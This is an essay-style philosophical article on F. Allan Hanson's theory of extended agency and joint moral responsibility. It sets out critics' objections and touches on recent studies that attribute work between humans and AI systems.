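# F. Allan Hanson's extended agency theory of moral responsibility

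## Where the idea of extended agency came from

Extended agency is the idea that when people can do something only with the help of tools, machines or animals, the agent is the whole combination. In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) concluded that moral responsibility for the act also belongs to the whole combination. F. Allan Hanson was a professor of anthropology at the University of Kansas who studied Polynesian societies and the effects of new technology on culture. His argument about responsibility depends on an argument about action that he published in 2004.

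Both arguments target methodological individualism, the view that only individual human beings act, so any explanation of a social event must come down to what individuals did and thought. Hanson took its clearest statement from the philosopher Antony Flew, who wrote that collectivities "can act only through the actions of their components". On this view, people on a committee raise a bank's rates, not the bank itself. A milder version, relational methodological individualism, still recognizes only individuals, but adds that nobody can understand them apart from their roles, relationships and shared beliefs. Hanson thought that even the great defenders of society as a thing in its own right had settled for something like this, including the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, whose 1917 essay "The Superorganic" gave Hanson a title to play on. The milder version is harder to refute, and one of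 Hanson's critics later defended something very close to it.

### Otto's notebook

Hanson's idea resembles a thesis in the philosophy of mind and is easily confused with it. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) claimed that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 100, plus 200 to select the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit at all. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the rotation on the screen differently from the same rotation inside the head, which everyone would count as thinking.

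Clark and Chalmers then moved from processing to belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, just as people believe thousands of things they are not thinking about. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what stored memory does for Inga. They also imagined a twin, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the natural explanation is that he has a different belief.

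Four features of the notebook support the claim:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some earlier time, which is why he wrote it down.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the last of these conditions, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. Even so, the conditions exclude many cases. Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to credit a standing belief to someone who consulted a guidebook once, and they expected the Internet to fail several of the conditions for most users.

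At the end of "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers accepted that an extended mind implies an extended self, so that Otto is a coupling of organism and notebook. They also briefly suggested that interfering with someone's environment may in some cases matter morally as much as interfering with their person, which would apply to a thief who takes Otto's notebook. This remark concerns wrongs done to Otto, not who is responsible for what Otto does, which is the question Hanson took up.

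### The New Superorganic

Hanson developed the idea of the extended agent from anthropology and the sociology of technology in *The New Superorganic* (2004). The idea began with an example from Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who wrote about communication and feedback, in which a blind man walks down a street with a stick. Bateson advised drawing the boundary of an agent so that it includes the lines of communication essential to the activity and does not cut across them. The agent is therefore the man, the stick and the street. When the same man sits down to read Braille, the agent becomes the man and the raised marks on the page. Hanson concluded that verbs describe agency better than nouns do, and preferred to identify an agency by its activity, such as "a man reading a book in Braille".

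Edwin Hutchins, who studied how crews navigate ships, argued that one can fully understand their calculations only by looking at the team, whose members coordinate with one another and with their instruments. Actor-network theory, an approach in sociology, goes further by treating people and things alike as participants in networks that act. In John Law's study of Portuguese exploration in the fifteenth century, the network includes ship designs, navigation techniques, winds, currents and the welcome that sailors did or did not get on the West African coast. Hanson liked the way such networks form and dissolve, but he wanted an agent as solid as a cyborg, which is part organism and part machine.

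Hanson's own contribution was a scheme for fitting computers into this picture. On this account, having a mind means managing information, which requires a memory to hold the information and an intelligence to process it. Either can be human or artificial. In the oral mode, both are human; in the textual mode, human intelligence processes what artificial memory holds, chiefly writing; and in the automated mode, both are artificial. Hanson used "artificial intelligence" very broadly, for any mechanical processing of information, including the operation of a telephone system, and traced its modest beginnings to the abacus and the Jacquard loom.

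Hanson's case against methodological individualism depends on the automated mode. He conceded that individualism "serves reasonably well" as long as a human being processes the information, but argued that it fails once a machine evaluates the information and determines the action. His example was a shop where one computer monitors the stock and sends orders to the warehouse, and another receives them and issues shipping instructions, with no human input.

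Most activities mix the modes. For example, a student looking up a book in a library's online catalogue uses human intelligence to decide to look for it and to work the computer, and human memory to recall the author or title and the reason for wanting it. The library's database is the artificial memory, and the hardware and software that turn a typed name into a call number and a location are the artificial intelligence. For Hanson, the agent that finds the book is the student, the database, the hardware and the software together. If the student then telephones a friend to discuss the book, a new agency forms, made up of the two people, the book, the telephone system and perhaps some notes.

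Hanson's detailed example was legal research. Lawyers in a common-law system have to find earlier decisions that bear on their own case. From the late nineteenth century, the West Publishing Company's staff sorted published American cases under more than 400 topics and some 40,000 subtopics, and lawyers came to mistake this filing system for the structure of the law. LEXIS, launched nationally in 1973, and WESTLAW, launched in 1975, let them search by keyword instead. A keyword search returns a list with no hierarchy, and the list changes with the wording of the query. Drawing on legal scholars, Hanson argued that lawyers who worked this way began to see the law as material they could assemble differently for different purposes. The share of nonlegal sources among the citations in US Supreme Court opinions also rose unevenly between 1960 and 1998, and the scholars who counted them thought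 the most likely reason was easy electronic searching. In Hanson's terms, legal thinking changed along with the agencies that do legal research.

### Two critics

In one of the comments the journal printed alongside the paper, Edward Rubin, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, accepted that keyword searching had changed how lawyers understand decided cases, but saw no need for a new kind of agent to explain it. Rubin preferred Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, in which all thought takes place in individual minds, and individuals build up shared understandings through language. On this view, we can say that a school of fish turns away from a shark, but it is better to explain what moved each fish and how their movements fitted together. Rubin also noticed that Hanson already explains the change in law this way, by describing how the technology affected the conceptual frameworks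 of individual decision makers.

Hanson replied that Rubin's approach was reasonable but was another case of relational methodological individualism. He argued for extended agency on grounds of parsimony, since one theory would cover legal research, library catalogues, expert systems that draw up wills, and Portuguese voyages.

Rubin has the stronger argument about the law. The legal case can be explained as lawyers using a new tool, and a theory's breadth does not show that a particular case requires it. The voyages raise another difficulty. They took place entirely in the oral and textual modes, where Hanson had said that individualism works reasonably well, yet he replied to another commentator, David Hakken, that the need for extended agency long predates automation. Hanson's best evidence is machines that make decisions without anyone monitoring them. But Rubin was willing to grant that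 a computer may act independently, as a fish does. The computer would then be a second agent alongside the human, and a further argument would be needed to show that the two form a single agent.

Robert Ulin, an anthropologist at Western Michigan University, objected on political grounds. People occupy different positions in a society, and Ulin thought a theory about agency in general would hide who controls the technology, who benefits from it and who is under surveillance. He also pointed out that artificial intelligence is a product of human labour and therefore a commodity. Marx had argued that commodities come to seem independent of the work that went into them, and calling a computer program an agent invites the same mistake.

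Hanson answered that varied membership is a defining feature of extended agency. Some agencies dominate or spy, such as an FBI operation under the USA Patriot Act, and others resist, such as political hackers with their computers. This answers the complaint about power fairly well, since the theory allows for such differences, but it doesn't answer the complaint about labour. In the catalogue example, Hanson listed the student, the database, the hardware and the software, but left out the librarians who entered the records and the programmers who wrote the code. Yet in the legal example, West's classifiers counted as part of the agency. Hanson gave no rule for when the makers of a tool belong to the agency that uses it, which is a serious omission in a theory of responsibility.

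### What Hanson took from Clark and Chalmers

Judging by the references, Hanson's idea of extended agency owes very little to Clark and Chalmers's article on the extended mind. His 2004 paper cites nothing by Clark or Chalmers, and its clearest link with their article is a shared source, Hutchins's 1995 book on navigation. The abstract of his 2008 paper, *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, lists the alternatives to individualism as cyborgs, actor-networks, extended agencies and distributed cognition, and does not mention the extended mind either.

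The accepted manuscript of Hanson's 2009 paper cites Clark's book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) twice, once for the phrase "skin bags" and once in a list of works that take agents to extend beyond the individual. It does not cite the 1998 article. The image is Clark's. He used it in *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, an essay on the website Edge, and a review of the book in First Things quotes a passage denying that the "biological skinbag" confines the mind. Hanson's account of agency was already five years old by 2009, so he seems to have taken the phrase from Clark and cited him for support, rather than getting the idea from him.

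The two theories also use different tests. For Clark and Chalmers, a thing counts as part of a person's mind only if it has a reliable and lasting link to that person. For Hanson, a thing is part of the agent if the people could not have done the deed without it, however briefly they used it. On Clark and Chalmers's test, a tourist who finds a museum with a borrowed guidebook gains no extended belief, but on Hanson's, the tourist and guidebook together may well be the agent that found the museum. In 2004, Hanson's everyday examples of extended agency included buying something on the Internet. By 2009, they included driving a nail. A hammer neither stores nor processes information, so the idea now covered cases outside the scheme of memory and intelligence that introduced it.

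Otto is an awkward case for Hanson's test. He could have asked a passer-by for the address, so strictly speaking he did not need the notebook to reach the museum. He needed it only to reach the museum by looking up the address in it, and any tool becomes indispensable to an act once the description of the act mentions it. Hanson tends to name agencies by their activities, which makes such descriptions easy to produce.

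Hanson saw that the test also lets in too much, since a car needs petrol, a road and gravity. In a note, Hanson set aside anything too trivial to matter or, like gravity and oxygen, "so constant" that one can disregard it. Clark and Chalmers, by contrast, treat the notebook's constant presence in Otto's life as a reason to include it.

### Extended minds without extended persons

Clark and Chalmers went from an extended mind to an extended self in a single paragraph. Lynne Rudder Baker, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts, rejected that step in *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis* (2009). She was willing to say that Otto and the notebook are parts of one cognitive system, but denied that Otto grows to include the notebook. People who brainstorm together may also form a cognitive system, she argued, but that is no reason to treat the group as an individual in the way each member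 is. She held that processing needs someone to do it: "There is no tool use without a tool user." If persons were only passing combinations of bodies and equipment, it would also be unclear what makes someone the same person from one day to the next.

Baker accepted that a device can be part of a person's body if it works together with the parts that keep the body functioning and stays permanently in place, inside the skin or attached to it. A neural implant meets these conditions, unlike Otto's notebook.

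A more generous form of the objection comes from the ethics of brain–machine interfaces, devices that link the nervous system to a machine. Even if some of Otto's beliefs are in the notebook, Otto himself extends that far only if a person and a person's mind always have the same boundary, and there is reason to doubt this. A notebook can hold standing beliefs but not experiences, which Clark and Chalmers themselves allowed may depend only on internal processes. Having experiences, and caring about what happens to oneself, is a large part of being a person, so Otto may keep some of his mind outside himself. Bateson's stick meets this standard better than the notebook does, because a practised user feels the pavement through it and may come to experience it as part of the body.

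Hanson can accept much of this. The student in the library is one component of an agency that also includes the catalogue, and later joins other agencies, so Hanson's theory does not require persons to extend beyond the skin. It does conflict with Baker's claim that the entities who act on the world are persons. If Baker is right, the student is an agent using a machine, as methodological individualists hold, and the two together are not an agent even though the student could not have managed without the machine.

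## The argument that people and tools are responsible together

Hanson first applied extended agency to moral responsibility in his 2008 paper. He proposed that responsibility for an action belongs to the whole agency that carried it out. In support, he argued from consequentialism, the view that results are what matter morally, that moral responsibility is a kind of causal responsibility. Anything that helps bring about an event is causally responsible for it, as wind is when it blows down a tree. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had instead listed causal responsibility as one of several senses of the word, alongside role, liability and capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that many discussions of computing rely on Hart's list.

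Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science at the University of Minnesota, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (Giere, 2008). He argued that even a consequentialist has no reason to hold an object morally responsible just because an outcome could not have happened without it. He added that there are good evolutionary and contemporary reasons not to do so.

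The phrase "a species of" helps to show why Giere is right about this. If moral responsibility is a species of causal responsibility, then whatever is morally responsible for an event must have helped to cause it, but it does not follow that whatever helped to cause it is morally responsible. Some further criterion has to distinguish the moral cases. An interest in results does not provide one, since a consequentialist can care only about results and still see no point in blaming a rope.

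In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2004), Giere described large research projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope as systems in which people and instruments produce knowledge together. He doubted that there is a straightforward fact about whether such a system has a mind of its own, and preferred to ask which description is most useful for studying science. He chose to treat only the people as agents, and defended this choice again in *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2006). Giere and Hanson therefore agree that the equipment is essential to what gets done, but disagree about whether this makes it part of the agent.

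### Who ranks the patients?

Hanson called "Beyond the Skin Bag" his second attempt at the subject. The paper begins with Eurotransplant, a computerized system that ranks patients waiting for donor organs. The ranking depends on compatibility, age, waiting time, the distance between donor and recipient, and the balance among the participating countries. The system is meant to be just and efficient, and Hanson reported a general belief that it achieves this better than earlier procedures, which relied entirely on human judgement. He asked whether moral responsibility for the rankings belongs only to the programmers and users, or also to the databases, hardware and software.

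One objection is that nobody punishes a computer when something goes wrong. Hanson replies that we may well blame it, and that blame marks moral responsibility as much as punishment does. This first reply is weak, because he points out later in the paper that people blame tools and machines for working badly without thinking them morally responsible.

His main argument doesn't depend on that remark. It runs as follows:

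1. Moral responsibility for an act lies with the subject that carried it out.
2. What counts as a subject is a social construct that varies between cultures and periods, so it need not be the individual human being.
3. If people can carry out an act only with nonhuman participants, the subject consists of all of them.
4. Moral responsibility for such an act therefore lies with the whole combination.

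Hanson called the conclusion joint responsibility. The opposing view, moral individualism, holds that only individual human beings can be morally responsible. Hanson described it as the "ethical twin" of methodological individualism. If only individuals act, only they can be responsible for the results.

Hanson collected examples from many societies to show that the subject varies. Black Elk, a Sioux healer, denied that he cured anyone himself. He said the power came from the outer world, and visions and ceremonies had made him "like a hole" through which it could reach people. If he came to think he was doing the work, the hole would close. In many of what Hanson called simpler societies, responsibility for an injury lies with the offender's whole lineage or clan, and the injured side may retaliate against any member. Hanson put the feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the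 McCoys, in the same class.

The examples show that people have held different beliefs about who acts, but not that any of these beliefs is right. Hanson does not ask readers to conclude that a power from the outer world cured Black Elk's patients. The clan is an even less helpful example, because most of his readers would think it unjust to kill a man for what his cousin did, and a moral individualist can say exactly why.

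Calling the subject a social construct also creates a problem for Hanson. He says that the individual has been the subject in his own society for some time. If a society's beliefs determine who the subject is, then moral individualism is correct in that society until its beliefs change. If they do not, then the variety of beliefs does not show who the subject is, and Hanson needs another argument that people and their tools are a single subject.

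The evidence does support the more modest claim that individualism is not the only way people have understood action, so a reader shouldn't reject the alternative just because it sounds strange. Hanson may have meant to show only this at that point in the paper. But neither Black Elk nor the clan combines a person with a tool. Black Elk credits a power that works through him, and a clan is made up of people.

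### A person with a gun

The case for including tools begins with the slogan "guns don't kill people; people kill people". Hanson called it absurd because it implies that having a gun is irrelevant to killing, when everybody knows that a person with a gun is far more dangerous than one without. He followed Evan Selinger and Timothy Engström, who drew on the philosopher Don Ihde, in holding that a man with a gun is a different subject from the same man without it. Bruno Latour, a founder of actor-network theory, had also discussed guns. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Latour?* explains that the example was part of his attack on dividing the world into subjects and objects.

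Hanson's criticism of the slogan is fair, but a methodological individualist can accept it. Guns make people more dangerous, which is a good reason to control them. Alcohol makes some people more dangerous too, but when a man starts a fight he would never have started sober, we say he started it drunk, not that he and the alcohol started it together.

If the man with the gun really is a different subject, another difficulty arises. Suppose he shoots someone and throws the gun in a river. The subject that fired the shot no longer exists, and the man the police arrest is only a former part of it. Hanson says extended agencies dissolve when their task is finished, but he doesn't explain what then happens to their responsibility. Presumably it has to stay with the man and not with the gun. The obvious reason is the one an individualist would give, that the man decided to fire.

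### Responsible machines and responsible wholes

Hanson distinguished two ways moral responsibility might extend beyond human beings. A nonhuman thing might be responsible in its own right, or responsibility might belong to a whole that includes nonhuman things. He defended only the second possibility.

To be responsible in its own right, a computer would need mental qualities such as intentionality (having states of mind that are about something), the capacity to act voluntarily, and awareness of consequences. Hanson noted that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and some cognitive scientists were more willing than most to credit machines with such qualities. Other writers preferred weaker terms, such as "quasi-responsible". Hanson thought that better machines and new ways of thinking might eventually produce plausible arguments for responsible machines, but that it was unwise to go that far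 yet. He also disliked asking whether a machine is responsible all by itself, because the question separates machines from people, as individualists do, and he wanted to overcome that separation.

Hanson repeated in a footnote that joint responsibility "does not advocate the moral responsibility of nonhuman things in their own rights". This is logically consistent, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack, such as the unanimity of a jury.

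Hanson did not always keep to this distinction. He introduced joint responsibility as the idea that responsibility "may apply to nonhuman as well as human beings", and he quoted with approval the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's remark that moral agency "is distributed over both humans and technological artifacts". The footnote and his discussion of a murder show that he does not give the hammer a small share of the blame. But a reader who saw only these two quotations could reasonably conclude that he does, because distributing something over several things normally means giving some to each.

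### The car and the rope

In Hanson's example, two people conspire to kill a third. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the road, where the other hits and kills the victim with a car. Everyone would agree that both conspirators are responsible. Each needed the other to carry out the killing, and they also needed the car.

Hanson accepted the usual limits on responsibility. We don't hold people morally responsible for what others force them to do or for consequences that nobody could have foreseen, and we excuse those who cannot tell right from wrong. He also accepted that only the conspirators were aware of what they were doing and free not to do it. But he held that awareness and freedom are not sufficient, because the deed must also have been done. His argument can be written out like this:

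1. There is no moral responsibility without awareness of consequences and freedom of choice.
2. In this case, only the two conspirators have awareness and freedom.
3. There is no moral responsibility for a deed that nobody did.
4. The conspirators and the car did this deed together, and the conspirators could not have done it without the car.
5. Moral responsibility for the deed therefore lies with the conspirators and the car as a whole.

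The conclusion does not follow. A murder must happen before anyone can be responsible for it, but we cannot infer from this who is responsible. Similarly, a woman cannot be a widow unless her spouse has died, but the dead spouse is not part of the widow.

To reach his conclusion, Hanson needs the principle he started from, that moral responsibility lies with the subject that carried out the act. Adding it makes the argument valid, but Hanson's own exceptions show that the principle is false as it stands. A defendant who cannot tell right from wrong may have carried out a killing and still not be responsible for it. A better principle would add the condition that the subject was aware and free. Hanson's conclusion would then depend on whether two people and a car, taken together, are aware and free.

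Hanson could answer that people and tools are responsible together because the people are responsible. When someone walks into a bank and robs it, we hold the whole person responsible, not just her brain, even though her legs can't understand what robbery is. Hanson comes close to making this argument when he calls the human component of an agency "the locus of the will".

This is probably the best defence of his view, but the comparison fails. We don't hold the robber's brain responsible in addition to the robber, but we do hold each conspirator responsible, and a court would convict each of them. Hanson assigns responsibility to the whole agency "rather than specifically to any human or nonhuman parts of them". Read literally, this means that neither the conspirators nor the car is responsible, which he surely didn't intend. If the conspirators are responsible too, it isn't clear what we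 gain by adding that the whole is responsible.

The difficulty is worse if the person who provokes the victim is a ten-year-old child and the driver has told the child that it is a prank. The child is as necessary to the killing as the conspirator was, and the driver supplies the awareness and the freedom. By Hanson's reasoning, the responsible subject would be the driver, the child and the car.

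Hanson applied the same argument to a good deed. Two rescuers save a toddler who has fallen into a well. One goes down with a rope tied around her waist and takes hold of the child, and the other pulls them both up. Without the rope there would be no rescue and nothing to be responsible for, so Hanson concluded that the rescuers and the rope are responsible together.

A moral individualist would praise the rescuers and be glad that they had a rope. The individualist can still treat the rope as important by calling it a "moral factor", Brey's (2014) term for any component of a network that has moral implications, whether a person, an animal, an artefact or a natural object. Brey offered the term as an alternative to treating artefacts as moral agents. The rope is a moral factor because a child's life depended on it, but that doesn't mean it deserves any of the praise.

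### Where an extended agency ends

If an agency includes everything its deed requires, then the agency that commits a murder includes the victim, since there can be no murder without one. In Hanson's example, the victim even takes an active part, because the plan to run him down works only if he chases one of the conspirators into the street. By the same reasoning, the toddler is part of the agency that carried out the rescue. Hanson remarks that there would have been no rescue without the rope, and this is equally true of the toddler and the well.

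Hanson was aware that his agencies have more members than he listed. In the footnote that sets aside trivial and constant things, he mentions fuel, the weather and the condition of the road, and gives the car's make and year as an example of something inconsequential. He explains that he is discussing general concepts, not the exact allocation of responsibility for particular events. That is a reasonable ground for leaving out fuel, but the victim of a murder is neither inconsequential nor a constant feature of the surroundings. Constancy is also a doubtful reason for leaving things out, because gravity is constant and still causes the death when a murderer pushes someone off a roof.

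Hanson's definition also gives no way to include tools in the agency while excluding murder victims. He says that agency extends beyond the individual when people can accomplish an action only with the "collusion" of other participants. If collusion means willing cooperation, neither victims nor tools such as cars and ropes are part of the agency, and if it means making an indispensable contribution, both are.

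In 2004, Hanson borrowed a test from Bateson that puts essential lines of communication inside the agent. This test gives no better result, because the murder depends on a message from one conspirator provoking the victim. The test would therefore count the victim as part of the agent too.

The natural solution is to say that the conspirators use the car to do something to the victim, and the rescuers use the rope to do something for the toddler. This gives the right membership in both cases, but we must first find out who was using what, and for what purpose, before we can say where the agency ends. The users are all human. Baker's point that tool use needs a tool user applies here, and a moral individualist could accept the solution without changing their position.

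Hanson could also accept that the victim is part of the agency and deny that this matters. Being part of a responsible whole does not make the car responsible by itself, so it wouldn't make the victim responsible either. This reply is consistent with what he wrote, but the murderers, the car and the victim would then all be members of the responsible agency, so we couldn't use membership to decide whom to blame. To single out the murderers, we would have to ask who knew what was happening and chose it, as moral individualists already do.

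This matters in practice at Eurotransplant, where the ranking of patients for organs depends on their age and how long they have waited. Because the ranking needs these patients, even one ranked too low to receive an organ in time is part of the agency that produced it. If she thinks the ranking is unfair, she will want to know who has to answer for it, and learning that the responsible party includes her will not help.

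### Giere's objection after 2009

Hanson cites Giere's reply in the first note of the 2009 paper but does not discuss it. Giere had objected to holding an object morally responsible because it was causally necessary. The new version avoids the objection in that form, because Hanson now says that the object is not responsible by itself and that nothing is responsible without awareness and freedom. He also no longer rests his case on consequentialism or describes moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility.

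But the argument still relies mostly on causal necessity. The car counts as part of the agency because the conspirators could not have done the deed without it, and the agency is responsible because it did the deed. Giere's objection that causal necessity does not make an object morally responsible needs only a small change to apply here. Being causally necessary does not make an object part of whatever is morally responsible, either. His account of the Hubble telescope shows that one can recognize everything the instruments contribute and still treat only the people as agents.

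Hanson would probably reply that this begs the question against him. He admits he is not using "responsibility" in its conventional sense, which he regards as a product of methodological individualism. He says that readers who want to consider joint responsibility must first recognize extended agency as a distinct theory of action. This fairly answers the charge that he misuses the word, but it also means that the murder and the rescue can illustrate joint responsibility only for readers who already accept extended agency, and give nobody else a reason to accept it.

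## How Hanson answers objections about punishment, intention and causation

Hanson spends much of the 2009 paper answering objections to joint responsibility that readers will have if they do not already accept extended agency. He also claims that the theory explains some ordinary judgments better than moral individualism does, and that believing it would make people behave better.

### Punishing a machine

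A moral individualist can object that a car has no share in moral responsibility because nobody punishes or rewards it. Hanson, who calls rewards and punishments "deserts", first replies that punishment is a consequence of a decision about responsibility, so it cannot be a criterion for making that decision. In many criminal trials, especially where the death penalty is possible, the court decides whether the defendant is guilty before it considers the sentence. In daily life, too, we decide that someone behaved badly before we punish them.

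Hanson is right about the order, but this does not answer the objection. A murderer the police never catch still deserves punishment. Individualists should therefore say that a machine cannot deserve punishment, whether or not anyone tries to punish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro, that computers cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. The same entry says that people are generally responsible when it would be appropriate to praise or blame them for what they did. If so, deserving blame is part of being responsible, and only the punishment itself comes later.

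Hanson also points out that we punish and reward many creatures we don't hold responsible. Psychologists give rats treats or electric shocks, parents discipline children too young to know better, and owners scold their dogs. These cases show that receiving punishment does not prove responsibility. But the individualist claimed that anything responsible must be capable of deserving punishment. To refute that, Hanson needs an example of something that is responsible but could not deserve punishment or reward. Rats, young children and dogs don't qualify because they are not responsible.

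Hanson's opening remark that blame marks responsibility is consistent with his later remark about blaming tools only if "blame" has two senses. Someone who blames a printer for a smudged page means that the fault is in the printer, while someone who blames a colleague for lying holds the lie against her. People who blame Eurotransplant's computers presumably use the word in the first sense.

Hanson's most original argument is that some punishments are directed at combinations of people and things. When a child breaks things with a toy or refuses to share it, a parent takes the toy away. If the trouble is in a sandbox, the parent removes the child instead. Either way, Hanson says, the parent ends an "offending toy-child relationship". Courts likewise separate a reckless driver from a car when they suspend the driver's licence. In each case, neither the person nor the thing could have committed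 the offence without the other.

Suspending a driver's licence is a poor example of breaking up a dangerous combination, because it keeps the driver out of every car, not just the one he drove recklessly, and his wife may still drive that one. Similarly, if a parent takes away one toy and the child smashes another, the original combination is gone but the problem remains. Taking the toy away is a punishment because the child minds losing it. But breaking up a dangerous combination need not punish anyone, since authorities also withdraw licences from people whose eyesight has failed.

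Corporations are harder for an individualist to explain, because courts can fine or even dissolve them and the public holds them responsible. But this is a reason to think that groups of people can be responsible, not that their equipment can belong to the responsible group. Hanson comes closer to equipment when he mentions research grants, which may pay for salaries, laboratory space and apparatus, and he treats the whole project team as the recipient of the reward. But a new microscope is part of the reward rather than a recipient of it. Hanson has also argued that rewards and punishments are a poor guide to responsibility, so he cannot use them as evidence that combinations are responsible.

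### The tightrope walker

Hanson sketches a similar argument about intentions. To intend something, he says, a person must will it and have a reasonable chance of doing it. Someone may wish to jump across the Grand Canyon but cannot intend to. Shalimar, the tightrope walker in Salman Rushdie's novel *Shalimar the Clown*, dreams of walking without the rope, and escapes from prison by running along a wall and then through the air. In the real world, Hanson says, he could want to do this but not intend it. Since nobody can walk a tightrope without a rope, Hanson concludes that the intention to walk one belongs to the walker and the rope together.

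This gets the requirement slightly wrong. A man who hurries to the station for a train that the railway has cancelled still intends to catch it. He needs to believe that the train is running. Shalimar can likewise intend on Monday to walk a rope on Saturday, before anyone has put one up, and he will still intend to walk it if a rival has secretly taken it down. His intention depends on what he believes about the rope. If anything outside his body could be part of that intention, it would more plausibly be something that stored his beliefs, like Otto's notebook.

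Even if he did need a real rope to intend, the rope would be a condition of his intending, not part of what intends. Hanson himself says that only the human component has a will. An example in *Computer systems* (2006) by Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who writes about technology and ethics, makes the difference clearer. John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and both see a gun at hand. John picks up the gun and shoots at her, and Jack does nothing. Johnson says that John has an "intending to act" that Jack lacks, and that it comes from John's freedom. The gun cannot supply it, because both men had a gun within reach.

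Hanson treats responsibility for the future in the same way. A father gives the car keys to his sixteen-year-old daughter, who has just got her licence, and tells her she is taking on new responsibilities. She must take care not to hit pedestrians or other cars, injure her passengers or get a speeding ticket. She can have these duties only once she is behind the wheel, so Hanson assigns them to the daughter and the car together.

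But the father is talking to his daughter, and only she can do what he asks. A duty can depend on something without belonging to it. For example, parents have a duty to feed their baby only because the baby exists, but the baby doesn't share that duty.

### Telling contributions apart

An individualist can accept that the car in the murder example helped to cause the death and still say that only the conspirators are morally responsible for it. Hanson replies that we can give the components different kinds of responsibility only if we can tell what each one did. He admits that this is easy in the rescue from the well, so his reply does not answer the objection for the rope, or presumably for the car. The reply applies only to systems in which computers make decisions.

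For these systems, Hanson relies on *Computer Systems and Responsibility*, a 2005 paper by Johnson and Thomas Powers. It argues that giving tasks to computers combines human and machine behaviour in a way that is "impossible to disaggregate in ascribing moral responsibility", which seems to support joint responsibility. But on the next page, in a sentence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Johnson and Powers discuss ascribing "more responsibility to persons who act with technology", and say that this requires understanding how the technology behaves. One can therefore study the machine to decide what its users and makers are responsible for.

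Hanson's own example is Tierra, the biologist Thomas Ray's computer simulation of evolution. It began with one digital creature, made of 80 instructions, that could copy itself. Processing time was scarce, so descendants with fewer instructions had an advantage. Small parasites appeared that exploited the larger creatures, some hosts became immune, and new parasites then got past their defences. Ray could not predict any of this. Hanson argues that if a system like Eurotransplant learned in a similar way, it would eventually become impossible to sort out what each part did, and "the only recourse" would be to hold the whole responsible.

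Tierra shows that programmers may be unable to predict what their programs will do, but that is different from being unable to tell the programmer's contribution from the program's. The division is unusually clear in this case, because Ray wrote the first creature and the conditions under which its descendants competed, and the program produced the rest without him.

Johnson discusses a more harmful program, which searches the Internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns better ways to break in. After a while, neither its designer nor its user may know exactly how it works. Johnson says this "makes no difference", because people who create or launch a program whose effects they can't foresee are taking a risk.

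Johnson nevertheless agrees with Hanson on much. She says that the designer, the program and the user "acted as one", and she refuses to treat machines like natural objects. A landmine that kills a child years after a war differs from a falling rock because someone designed it to explode and someone else buried it. Johnson therefore calls computers moral entities but not moral agents. This answers the objection about causation better than Hanson does, because it explains why a machine is morally different from the wind without giving the machine a share of the blame, and it always includes the designer, whom Hanson's examples often leave out.

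How well we can separate human and machine contributions can partly be tested. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, tested a program called CoTrace on 638 logged conversations between people and AI models. CoTrace breaks each goal into small requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan, and uses a language model to identify which earlier remarks led to each one, directly or indirectly. It then adds up the influence of each party's remarks. The AI did 96 to 99% of the work but only 11 to 26% of the shaping of goals. Many of the logs came from older models such as GPT-4o, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems, but the study shows that a detailed log makes a rough division possible.

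Kim and colleagues warn that their scores are estimates and do not measure responsibility. Two graders who used CoTrace to review the same student's conversations found broadly similar patterns of AI use but disagreed about what the student deserved. One gave the student a mark of 0, and the other left the original mark of 100 unchanged.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that comes closer to the medical decisions that interested Hanson. In a simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant treated a patient with sepsis, and the treatment failed. The method estimated an 82% chance that treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI at one step. It attributed 45.6% of the effect of overriding the AI to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and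 the other 54.4% to changes in the patient's condition. The method needs a causal model of the whole process and some further assumptions, which are much easier to supply in a simulation than in a hospital.

In some collaborations, the contributions are harder to separate. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, consider mathematical results that researchers obtained with AI. They think a percentage split would be extremely difficult to calculate, because time spent, length of text, number of proof steps and originality can all give different answers. After a long exchange of ideas, the contributions may be too intertwined to reconstruct. Hanson's premise is therefore sometimes true. But Tian and Narayanan do not accept his conclusion, because they hold that AI assistance "does not by itself transfer responsibility away from the authors".

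They are right to keep the two questions separate. Suppose two hunters fire carelessly at the same moment, and a single pellet blinds a third man. If nobody can tell whose pellet it was, we may have good reason to hold both hunters responsible, but we have no reason to hold their guns responsible too. Not knowing how to divide responsibility among those who can bear it doesn't make anything else able to bear it.

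Hanson expects the reply that the difficulty is only practical. He says individualists face the same difficulty with a single person, whose behaviour results from genes, childhood, training and momentary impulse. They hold the person responsible as an "undifferentiated whole" without trying to measure each factor, and Hanson sees no difference when the whole includes computers.

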